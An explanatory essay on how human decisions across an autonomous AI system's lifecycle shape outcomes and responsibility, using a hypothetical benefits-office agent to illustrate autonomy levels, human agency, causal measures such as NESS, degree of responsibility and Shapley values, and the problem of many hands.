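# Where human choices shape an autonomous AI system, from purchase to shutdown

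## The people and decisions behind an autonomous system

An autonomous AI system selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include a munition that picks its own target, a cargo ship that steers itself around other vessels, and an office program that reads case files and stops payments. Each depends on people to decide whether to have it, what it should pursue, where to use it and how to set it up. People may also check what it does, and they can switch it off. These choices span the system's lifecycle, from the decision to have it to its retirement.

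Human choices vary in how much they change what an autonomous system does and in how much moral responsibility they carry. The two don't always match, because a choice may greatly affect an outcome that the person who made it had no way of foreseeing. Researchers, lawyers and diplomats have worked on both questions in most detail for military AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from that debate, but the same questions arise wherever an organisation lets software act.

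### A benefits office

In a hypothetical case, a city benefits office buys an AI agent, a program that can plan several steps and operate other software, to flag and suspend suspicious payments. The director gives it the objective "money recovered". A manager extends the agent to a type of household nobody has tested it on. An analyst sets a low threshold for flagging, so weak signs of fraud are enough. A caseworker approves each suspension before it takes effect. A head of service has the authority to halt the whole system but leaves it running.

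One family that has done nothing wrong loses its income. Each of these people could say, with some truth, that someone else's decision caused the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and it becomes difficult to hold any one of them responsible.

### Autonomy as a choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from its capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without its user. A simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day, with nobody watching, therefore has much more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every step.

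The scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator leads the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's part. A consultant gives direction and preferences while the agent leads. An approver, such as the caseworker in the benefits office, lets the agent do the work but must sign off on consequential steps. An observer only watches, but can intervene.

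Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, apply these levels to public offices and add a second scale for what an agent can reach, which they call "agency" (distinct from the human agency of the people around the system). At the bottom, the agent only reasons over text that someone gives it. Higher up, it can read outside records, then write drafts that a caseworker can still amend. At the top, it makes final submissions, payments and changes to authoritative records, all of which are hard to undo. They point out that a human signature does not make an action easier to reverse. The benefits agent sits at or near the top of this scale. The office can restore a payment later, but by then the family may have missed its rent.

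An agent that waits for a caseworker's signature can still do part of its work autonomously. It selects the records to compare and the households to flag without a person directing those steps, and the caseworker can approve or refuse only what reaches the screen. For this reason it helps to look at each function separately, as Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) recommend in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*. The same machine may plan its own path, which troubles few people, and identify human targets by their faces, which troubles many. They add that the label "autonomous" is a poor guide to danger. A tool that only advises commanders leaves humans in charge but could still lead to many more civilian deaths.

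Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has some evidence that an agent's autonomy depends on how much people grant it, as well as on the model's capability. It measured how long its coding agent works in a single turn. Among the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile), the duration rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced a jump with each release. The company suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work, but it also lists product improvements as a possible cause, so it is unclear how much of the change came from users.

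An agent's behaviour depends on its model, the software that runs the model, the tools the agent can use and the environment around it. Anthropic warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured setup or an overly permissive tool. Safin and Balta note that one deployment may give a model read-only access to a database while another lets the same model write to it. In the benefits office, somebody chose to let the agent suspend payments rather than only list them.

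### Human agency

A person can hold a place in this chain and have no real say. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that a research team based at the University of Southern Denmark developed with 49 outside experts, contains a definition that helps to tell the difference. Human agency, in dealings with an AI system, is the capacity to do three things:

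1. understand and reasonably foresee the system's functions and effects in the relevant context;
2. deliberate and decide on suitable action in time;
3. act in a way that can affect the use of the system.

A person must have all three to meet the definition. The caseworker has the power to act because she can click "reject". But if the screen shows a risk score without reasons and the next case is already waiting, she cannot foresee what her approval will do to the family and has no time to deliberate about it. The analyst understands thresholds and has all week to choose one, but may not know that the manager has extended the agent to new households. The head of service can stop everything, but will see a reason to do so only if staff report problems to senior management.

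Bode (2026), who led the project, described the caseworker's predicament in general terms at UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. She called human control "nominal" when people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform them. She concluded that a human presence at the moment of use does not guarantee human judgment.

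Some of the experts read the definition as describing only users, although most of their own suggestions concerned earlier stages. The AutoPractices Project means it to cover everyone involved across the lifecycle, including both the director and the caseworker in the benefits office. The project wrote the definition for armed forces and assumes that the people concerned act in good faith and do not set out to break the law. The three capacities are not specific to weapons, so they also apply to a civilian office. The assumption of good faith needs more care, because human agency makes a good decision possible but does not guarantee one. A director who foresaw that the agent would cut off innocent families, thought it over and went ahead would still have all three capacities in full.

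### From nine stages to six decision points

An autonomous system is most autonomous during use, as an essay from the Hoover Institution observes, so anyone who looks for human control only then will find little. An article in Just Security describes control over a weapon as a series of judgments that developers, commanders and operators make over the weapon's whole life, rather than as one person pulling a trigger.

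The most detailed map of those judgments comes from a research group at the standards body of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024) is a white paper on defence systems, and one of its stated purposes is to determine human responsibility and accountability at every stage. It has nine stages:

1. the time before development, when decision-makers set the system's aims and limits;
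2. research and development;
3. procurement and acquisition, through which an organisation obtains the system;
4. testing, together with other checks that the system works as intended;
5. considering the human, which covers education, training and the fit between people and system;
6. political and strategic considerations, such as the risk that a conflict escalates;
7. command and control at the operational level, above the units in the field;
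8. tactical employment, meaning use by those units;
9. a review of the system, which may lead to its reuse or retirement.

A civilian organisation that buys its systems has no tactical employment in the military sense and leaves most research and development to the seller. For such a buyer, the nine stages reduce to six points where a person's choice can change what the system does.

| Decision point | Who decides in the benefits office | Lifecycle stages involved |
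|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The office, as buyer | Before development; procurement and acquisition |
| Objective | The director | Before development; political and strategic considerations |
| Place of use | The manager | Before development; testing; operational-level command |
| Settings | The analyst | Research and development, through the seller's defaults; testing; operational-level command |
| Approval and override | The caseworker | Education and training; tactical employment |
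| Stopping | The head of service | Operational-level command; review, reuse or retirement |

The table is only a loose fit. Testing, for instance, has no row because it bears on two choices, showing both which households the agent works well for and how many false alarms a given threshold produces. Training determines whether the caseworker's approval is a meaningful check. The seller's engineers do not appear in the middle column, but their choices affect the office through the product it buys and the defaults that nobody changes.

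### Two meanings of "lifecycle"

A numbered list suggests that each stage ends before the next begins. In June 2026, shortly before the Geneva talks, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues explained in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* that people from different professions use "lifecycle" to mean different things, often without noticing.

Engineers see the life of an autonomous system as a sequence of phases: planning, design, development, deployment, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. Some activities repeat within a phase, but the phases follow in order. Dividing the work this way lets an organisation assign each safeguard to a phase. It can specify in which phase it will test, who signs the result, and what must be true before the project moves on.

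Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists tend to see an autonomous system as sociotechnical, a working whole made up of people, organisations and technology. In this view, institutions, professional habits, legal duties, political incentives and the technology affect one another for as long as the system exists. Dorsey and colleagues argue that many of the most significant risks of military AI arise from these interactions, and that responsibility emerges from continuing relationships between engineers, commanders, procurement officials, legal advisers and the people the system affects.

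In the benefits office, someone who follows the engineering sequence can inspect the objective set at the planning phase, the threshold set at configuration and the approval given in operation. But an inspector who checks each phase separately could pass all of them and miss the loop that the sociotechnical view brings out. The director's target gives the analyst a reason to set the threshold low. A low threshold sends more cases to the caseworker, who then has less time for each and approves more of them without reviewing them properly. The director sees those approvals as money recovered, so the target seems to be working.

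Aviation already considers both the people and the decisions behind an aircraft. Conn, Assaad and Tessier note that the industry treats an aircraft as part of a system that includes regulators, engineers, manufacturers, pilots and passengers. After a mid-air collision, investigators examine that system's entire lifecycle and may find that the primary failure happened long before the flight.

The sociotechnical picture also has a weakness. If everything influences everything else, it is hard to say what any particular person should have done. Dorsey and colleagues want to use both pictures, and their most practical proposal is documentation that starts at the planning phase and records intended uses, assumptions, known limits and human reviews. If the benefits office had kept a list of the kinds of household in the original tests, the manager could have consulted it before extending the agent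 to others. The IEEE stages fall somewhere between the two pictures. Some must follow one another, but many overlap, and the framework adds five activities that continue throughout, including risk assessment and the transfer of knowledge and accountability from one group to the next.

### Four senses of "responsible"

"Who was responsible for what happened to the family?" is several questions. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates them with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The scheme starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an individual, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, a failure to act or a consequence. The phrase "is responsible for" has four senses.

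Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose the family's score only just crossed the analyst's low threshold, and that this threshold, the extension to untested households, the caseworker's approval and the agent's access to the payment system were together enough to stop the money. With a higher threshold, the other conditions would not have been enough, so the analyst's choice was a cause. The manager's and the caseworker's choices were causes for the same reason.

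Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with an actor's position. An AI system can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties. They also say that a fairly assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. A caseworker ordered to examine every suspension carefully and also to clear the queue by evening has not been fairly assigned a role, because the two duties conflict and probably cannot both be met with the support available.

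Legal responsibility, or liability, means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act together with a guilty state of mind. Negligence, the civil wrong most relevant to AI, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues leave out public law, which governs public bodies. This omission matters little for a ship or a car, but it is serious for a city benefits office, because a family would ordinarily rely on public law to challenge the decision to stop its payments.

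Moral responsibility has two layers, attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person who helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The person is accountable, and so deserves blame, only if they also failed in a moral duty or in the care that people owe one another. Porter and colleagues argue that neither layer applies to AI systems because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the ground that these systems lack consciousness or understanding. Institutions can be responsible in both ways, at least through the people who make them up, so the city itself can be to blame along with its staff.

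The four senses depend on one another only partly. Causing a harm is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility but sufficient for neither. Confusion on this point has practical consequences. For example, Porter and colleagues cite 2022 guidance from NHS England that advised investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame.

The paper's example of a fatal collision between a crewless cargo ship and a crewed vessel shows that a person can have role-responsibility without being morally responsible. A remote operator on shore sees the danger, but the connection fails before he can change course. The ship switches to autonomous operation with salt on its camera lenses, and its software cannot classify the other vessel in time. The operator had role-responsibility because avoiding collisions was his job. Under the paper's conditions,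 he is not morally responsible for failing to steer away, because he could not have acted otherwise after the connection failed.

Those conditions closely match the three capacities in the AutoPractices definition. Knowledge corresponds to the capacity to foresee, and control corresponds to the capacities to decide in time and to act with effect. A person whose position denies them these capacities therefore has a strong excuse, but the excuse is weaker if they could have acquired what they lacked. The manager did not know how the agent would treat the new households, but he could have asked for a test before extending it to them.

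## How to tell how much a choice contributed to an outcome

The test for causal responsibility that Porter and colleagues suggest shows only whether a choice was a cause of the family's loss. They deliberately avoid asking which cause mattered most. But a city that wants to prevent the next wrongful suspension has to compare causes, because it can't change everything at once. Computer scientists have proposed ways to compare them that start from a simple legal test.

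### The "but for" test

An action is a "but for" cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the caseworker had clicked "reject", the family would have kept its income, so her approval was a "but for" cause of the loss.

The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest so dry that either lightning or an arsonist's match would set it alight. If both happen, neither passes the test, because the forest would still have burned if only one had happened. The fire therefore seems to have no cause. The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a judgment on insurance claims from the Covid-19 pandemic, discusses a case in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push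 was necessary, yet it seems right to call each one a cause.

The same problem can arise at the benefits office. Suppose the family instead has two claims on file. The seller tested the agent on claims like the first, and the agent flags it only because the analyst set a low threshold. The second comes from the untested type of household that the manager added, and the agent performs so badly on those households that it would have flagged the claim at any threshold. A flag on either claim is enough to suspend all the family's payments. The analyst and the manager can each correctly say that the family would have lost its income anyway, so under the "but for" test neither caused the harm.

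### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The test that Porter and colleagues use avoids this problem. Hart and his fellow legal scholar Tony Honoré described it, and Richard Wright later developed it and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event passes if it belongs to some set of things that actually happened that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that event. The purchase, the objective, the low threshold, the approval and the failure to halt were together enough to stop the family's money. Without the low threshold, the rest were not enough, so the analyst's choice was a cause. If the extension to untested households replaces the low threshold in this set, the same reasoning shows that the manager's choice was also a cause.

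Halpern's main criticism is that the test doesn't define "enough". In an example from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it together seem to be enough for death, which would make Claire a cause of Pamela's death even though David killed her. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers that the first two events are enough without this, since Pamela dies either way. He also asks where the additions would end, since someone could also insist on including her lack of immunity or the absence of an antidote.

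Another difficulty is deciding what else people could have done. One factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The first discharge is clearly a cause. Whether the second is a cause depends on the first factory's options. If the first factory could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second factory's 13 never make the difference. If it could have released 4 instead, the 13 would make the difference in that case. In the benefits office, the threshold can be set to many values, while the caseworker has only two options. Comparing the contributions of the caseworker and the person who set the threshold requires first listing what each could have chosen.

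Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl make this step explicit with a causal model, which lists the relevant variables, the values each can take and the equations that connect them. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it, either as things stood or once some other facts in the model are changed. A further condition excludes backups that never came into play. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have hit it, only Suzy's throw is a cause.

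The verdict depends on the model, which Halpern considers an advantage. When a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer may examine the bend while a politician examines the drinking age, and each can learn something useful. But people can also choose a model that protects them from blame. The software seller could model the benefits office with the product as a fixed background condition and only the staff making choices.

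### Degree of responsibility

The causal model makes it possible to count how far a choice was from being decisive. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed this formula:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the choice. A choice that was not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner receives 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6. For the bus, if 14 people are enough and 20 push, six must step back before any one push matters, so each person scores 1/7.

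In the benefits office, the family loses its income if all of these conditions hold:

- the office bought the system;
- the director set "money recovered" as the objective;
- the analyst set a low threshold, or the manager extended the system to untested households;
- the caseworker approved the suspension;
- nobody halted the system.

All of them held, and so did both alternatives in the third condition.

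| Choice | Other changes needed before it is decisive (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 0 | 1 |
| Objective | 0 | 1 |
| Low threshold | 1 (no extension to untested households) | 1/2 |
| Use on untested households | 1 (a higher threshold) | 1/2 |
| Approval | 0 | 1 |
| Failure to halt | 0 | 1 |

The scores add up to 5, so they are not shares of a whole. A score of 1 means that a different choice at that point would have saved the family's income, with everything else unchanged. A score of 1/2 means that one other choice would also have had to change. The threshold and the extension can each produce the flag alone, so the city would have to correct the threshold and withdraw the extension to prevent it. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in engineering, where a component that scores 1 has no backup.

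Courts don't necessarily divide responsibility this way. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law under which a wrongdoer is no less responsible when another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under that principle, the analyst could not halve his liability by pointing to the manager's mistake.

### Degree of blame

A person's degree of responsibility does not depend on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, which is the average of the person's degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each situation was.

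"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each man believed he had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

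The caseworker is in a similar position whenever a flag appears on her screen. If the flag is wrong and she approves it, an innocent family loses its income and her degree of responsibility is 1. If the flag is right, no innocent family suffers and her degree of responsibility for such a harm is 0. A caseworker who thinks a flag has a 5% chance of being wrong therefore has this degree of blame:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

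Another caseworker has read an audit that puts the chance at 40%. Her degree of blame for the same click is 0.40, eight times the first caseworker's, although both have a degree of responsibility of 1 for what happened to the family.

The calculation assumes that both caseworkers expect the suspension to take effect once they approve it. If the second caseworker believed that someone would catch half of the wrongful suspensions before any money stopped, her figure would fall to 0.20. Trust in a later check lowers the degree of blame even if nobody carries it out. Even when the figure for one decision is low, the expected harm over many decisions can be large. If the first caseworker approves 200 such flags, she should expect about ten of them to be wrong.

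On these figures, the caseworker who did not read the audit has a lower degree of blame, which seems to reward ignorance. Chockler and Halpern address this with the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about the side effect, so his degree of blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the effect is well documented in the medical literature, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he should have known, his degree of blame is high. Similarly, if the city sent the audit to all its caseworkers, 0.40 may be the right figure for both women. The formula does not determine which state of knowledge to use. Halpern suggests that actual beliefs matter for intent, while liability may depend on what the person should have believed.

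Chockler and Halpern use "blame" in a narrow sense that leaves out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter for moral blame.

### Why the count cannot rank the people involved

The degree of responsibility gives the maximum score of 1 to everyone who could have blocked the harm. The purchase, the objective, the approval and the failure to halt all score 1, so the city can't use the scores to decide which of them to worry about most. If three more managers had the power to halt the system as an extra safeguard and none used it, each of them would also score 1 and nobody else's score would fall.

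Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They note that the only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, although those voters may feel they share the responsibility. Halpern later discussed several variants, such as a score of 1/2^k, which falls faster as more changes are needed, and weights for people who control more votes. The choices in the benefits office still tie under both of these variants, because a choice that needs no other changes still scores 1.

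The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, does produce shares. To calculate it, you add the six choices one at a time, in each of the 720 possible orders. In each order, the choice that completes the conditions for the harm gets all the credit, and a choice's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. The low threshold completes the conditions only if it comes after the purchase, objective, approval and failure to halt, and the extension comes last. This happens in 24 orders, so the threshold's share is 1/30. The extension has the same share, and the other four choices get 7/30 each.

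An indispensable choice now counts seven times as much as the threshold, compared with twice as much under the simple count. The facts are the same, so neither ratio should carry much weight by itself. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), a paper on finding the causes of faults in computer systems, gives a reason to prefer the Shapley value. In its comparison, a method that looks only at the smallest set of changes can rank a component that matters in one small combination above one that matters in hundreds of slightly larger combinations, whereas the Shapley value takes all the combinations into account.

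Even so, it cannot show whether the director or the caseworker contributed more. Their choices are interchangeable in the list of conditions, so any method that uses only that list and treats people alike must give them the same score. Ranking them requires other information, such as what each could foresee, how hard it would have been to act differently, and how many other families the same choice affected.

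### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for the right measure. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio describes two equally plausible ways to judge the size of a contribution, by how close a cause comes to being necessary for the outcome or by how close it comes to being sufficient. In her example of a bean dish, the black beans make up much of the dish, but any other beans would have done. The cilantro is a small ingredient, but nothing else can replace it. The beans contribute more if we measure closeness to sufficiency, and the cilantro contributes more if we measure closeness to necessity. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between these answers and concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

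Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, after surveying at least seven kinds of measure. They argue that we can usually appeal to something else that comes in degrees instead of degrees of causation. Suppose two people each pour ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes it, but all but a drop of the second person's evaporates. We can say that the first person caused more pollution without saying that he was more of a cause.

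This advice helps the benefits office with only some questions. A year's wrongful suspensions give it a total to divide between the analyst and the manager, but one family's loss of income on one day has no obvious amount to divide. If a higher threshold would have spared 300 families and withdrawing the extension would have spared 40, the city knows that raising the threshold would help more, whatever it thinks about degrees of causation.

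Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, defend the view that causation comes in degrees. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who give a cause a middling score may be unsure whether it was a cause at all. Illari and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause. In other experiments, people rated how much each member of a cooking team contributed to its success. When one high score was enough for the team to win, members were rated lower if three of them achieved it than if only one did. Chockler and Halpern's formula closely predicts such ratings. These findings are good evidence about how people think, but they don't show that the ratings measure anything in the world.

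In the stronger part of their reply, Illari and colleagues argue that an imperfect measure can help in practice even when experts disagree about the best one. A patient whose low blood sugar has a dozen causes, for example, needs to know which to change first. They still agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility. But *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility* (2024) defends the principle that a person's moral responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution. In the benefits office, where the director and the caseworker tie on causal contribution, that principle would make them equally responsible whatever each of them knew.

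### Chance outcomes and several agents

The calculations so far assume that the same choices always lead to the same result. An AI agent may behave differently on two runs with identical inputs, so a different choice may only change how likely an outcome is.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose spraying raises his neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a neighbour, Glenn, who catches one. If a hidden fact about each person's immunity settles who falls ill, two-thirds of the people with colds would have caught one anyway, so the probability that the spraying made the difference for Glenn is one-third. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study processes that remain random even when every hidden fact is known. If there are no hidden factors, the probability that the cause was necessary is the chance that the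 outcome would not have occurred without it, which is 80% for Glenn. The same statistics therefore give different answers depending on whether the outcome was settled in advance or truly random.

When hidden factors affect both the choice and the outcome, an analyst can usually find only a range for the probability that the choice was necessary. Suppose the analyst uses a low threshold in districts with messy records, and the agent wrongly suspends 50 of the 500 innocent families there. In the other districts, the analyst uses a high threshold, and the agent wrongly suspends 10 of 500. A trial then shows that a high threshold everywhere would lead to 40 wrongful suspensions, 30 of them in the messy districts. At most 30 of the original 50 families would have lost their money anyway, so the low threshold was necessary for at least 20 of them, or 40%. But the 30 might be entirely different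 families, in which case the low threshold was necessary for all 50. The probability that it was necessary for any one of the 50 therefore lies between 40% and 100%.

With a fixed risk score, lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the 30 must be among the 50 and the answer is exactly 40%. If the agent behaves randomly, the 30 may not all be among the 50. Watson and Beckers show that other assumptions, better suited to random processes, can narrow the range. One such assumption is that no hidden fact ever makes a suspension certain or impossible.

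For several agents, Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the idea behind NESS with the Shapley value. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop. For the second car the chance was 60%. The calculation needs four crash probabilities:

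- 1 if neither car brakes;
- 0.6 if only the second brakes;
- 0.2 if only the first brakes;
- 0.12 if both brake, since both must then fail to stop (0.2 × 0.6).

The first car's share is the average of what its failure to brake adds to the risk when the other car brakes (0.6 − 0.12) and when it does not (1 − 0.2), which is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that braking could have removed. The calculation assigns more responsibility to the car with the better chance of stopping. It would also break the tie between a caseworker whose screen rarely lets her spot a mistake and a head of service whose order to halt would certainly work, giving the head of service the larger share. Another approach uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much an operator adds to a machine's recommendation.

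Developers face the same problem when a group of AI agents fails at a task. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) treats a step as a decisive error if correcting it would have led to success. Several steps may qualify, and by convention the earliest is the root cause. In the benefits office, the purchase would be the root cause under that convention, only because it came first. Decisive steps are also hard to find. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time, though newer models have since overtaken the ones they used.

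*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes open-source software that takes a more direct approach. It reruns a chosen step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far its developer has validated it on artificial cases with known answers. The benefits office could use such a tool to learn how often its agent would have flagged the family under a higher threshold. The office could not rerun the director's choice of objective this way, because that choice also changed how the analyst and the caseworker behaved.

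## Moral responsibility when many people contribute

The director and the caseworker tie on any causal score that treats people alike, but they may not deserve equal blame.

### Four conditions and four excuses

Porter and colleagues describe blame as requiring causation, foreseeability, control and a failure of duty or care. Each condition has a matching excuse: "it would have happened anyway", "I couldn't have known", "I had no choice" and "I did nothing wrong".

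An official who investigated a family alone, weighed the evidence and stopped its payments could rarely use any of these excuses. When an office divides that work, everyone may have one. In the version of the benefits case where the family has two claims on file, the excuses might look like this:

| Person | Condition in doubt | Excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Wrongdoing | Recovering public money is a legitimate aim |
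| Analyst | Cause | The agent would have flagged the family's second claim at any threshold |
| Manager | Knowledge | Nobody had told him how the agent performs on the new households |
| Caseworker | Control | The queue left her no time to examine the case |
| Head of service | Knowledge | Staff had reported no problems |
| Seller's engineers | Wrongdoing | The product met the specification in the contract |

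Some of these excuses are weaker than they look. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused all the environmental damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but particular supervisors ignored early warnings that key safety equipment might fail. Similarly, the manager may not be to blame for everything that happened to the family, but he extended the agent to new households without a test.

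Thompson is also strict about ignorance as an excuse. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen a particular subordinate's exact mistake, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. A director who measures success by money recovered should expect somebody to set a low threshold, even without knowing who.

### The problem of many hands

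Thompson first analysed the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), with the officials of a modern state in mind. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask what each official caused and did willingly, and whether their excuses are valid.

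In his 2014 paper, Thompson argues that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible. If we blame only the organisation, he says, we have to treat all its members as equally guilty or excuse them all. He does not object to fining the organisation as well as holding individuals responsible. He also admits that his approach has a limit, since the faults of individuals, even added together, may be much smaller than the harm.

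Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart use a stricter definition in their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, an article about Volkswagen, quotes their explanation that this can happen when no member of a group knows enough to foresee a harm, although the group could foresee it by combining what its members know.

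In the benefits office, the analyst knows that a low threshold lets the agent act on weak evidence. The manager knows that the new households often have irregular incomes. Either fact may seem harmless alone, but anyone who knew both would expect the agent to suspend innocent families.

TU Delft's course text *The Problem of Many Hands* gives the example of a fire brigade whose outfits contain a promising new material. The material becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder, and an employee who cleans the outfits dies of cancer. Four people contributed, including the director who hired the designer, but the text concludes that none of them is responsible. Under the stricter definition, this is a case of many hands only if the brigade as a whole could have discovered the danger, for instance by having the designer talk to the cleaning staff. If nobody could have discovered it, the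 death was an accident and the brigade is not responsible either.

The two definitions can also give different results for the benefits office. If the manager should have asked for a test, he is individually responsible, so the strict definition does not apply. Thompson's looser definition still does, because an investigator would have to work through six people's excuses to find out that he was responsible.

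The 2015 book distinguishes five meanings of responsibility, including blameworthiness, liability and an obligation to bring something about, and describes a version of the problem for each. Someone in a group may therefore be obliged to put things right even if nobody in it is to blame.

### Four barriers in computing

Software makes further excuses available. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that hands important functions to computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum as a co-author, returned to all four:

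- Many hands: teams and companies produce most software, so it is hard to trace a harm to one person.
- Bugs: developers can shrug off responsibility by treating errors as unavoidable.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent.
- Ownership without liability: companies own software and profit from it without accepting responsibility for the harm it does.

A family could meet all four barriers in a single complaint to the benefits office. The caseworker says that the computer flagged the claim. Her manager sends the family to another department, which refers them to the software's seller. The seller replies that no software is perfect and that its licence excludes liability.

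Nissenbaum wanted to remove these barriers, which assumes that someone is responsible. Other philosophers have argued that nobody may be responsible for what some machines do.

### Matthias on learning machines

The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias introduced this idea. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives on the basis of them.
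2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is responsible while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. In a growing number of cases, nobody can make up for this by supervising the machine, because it works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks.
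5. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible for some of the machine's actions.

A candle illustrates the second premise. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

Matthias then imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift was not faulty in the ordinary sense. It learns by trial and error while in service, so it has to make some mistakes to improve, and its manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

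If the agent in the benefits office does not learn after installation, the third premise does not strictly apply, but the argument can be adapted. Porter and colleagues point out that developers do not give machine-learning systems complete instructions for reaching a goal, so the systems' outputs are harder to predict than those of traditional software.

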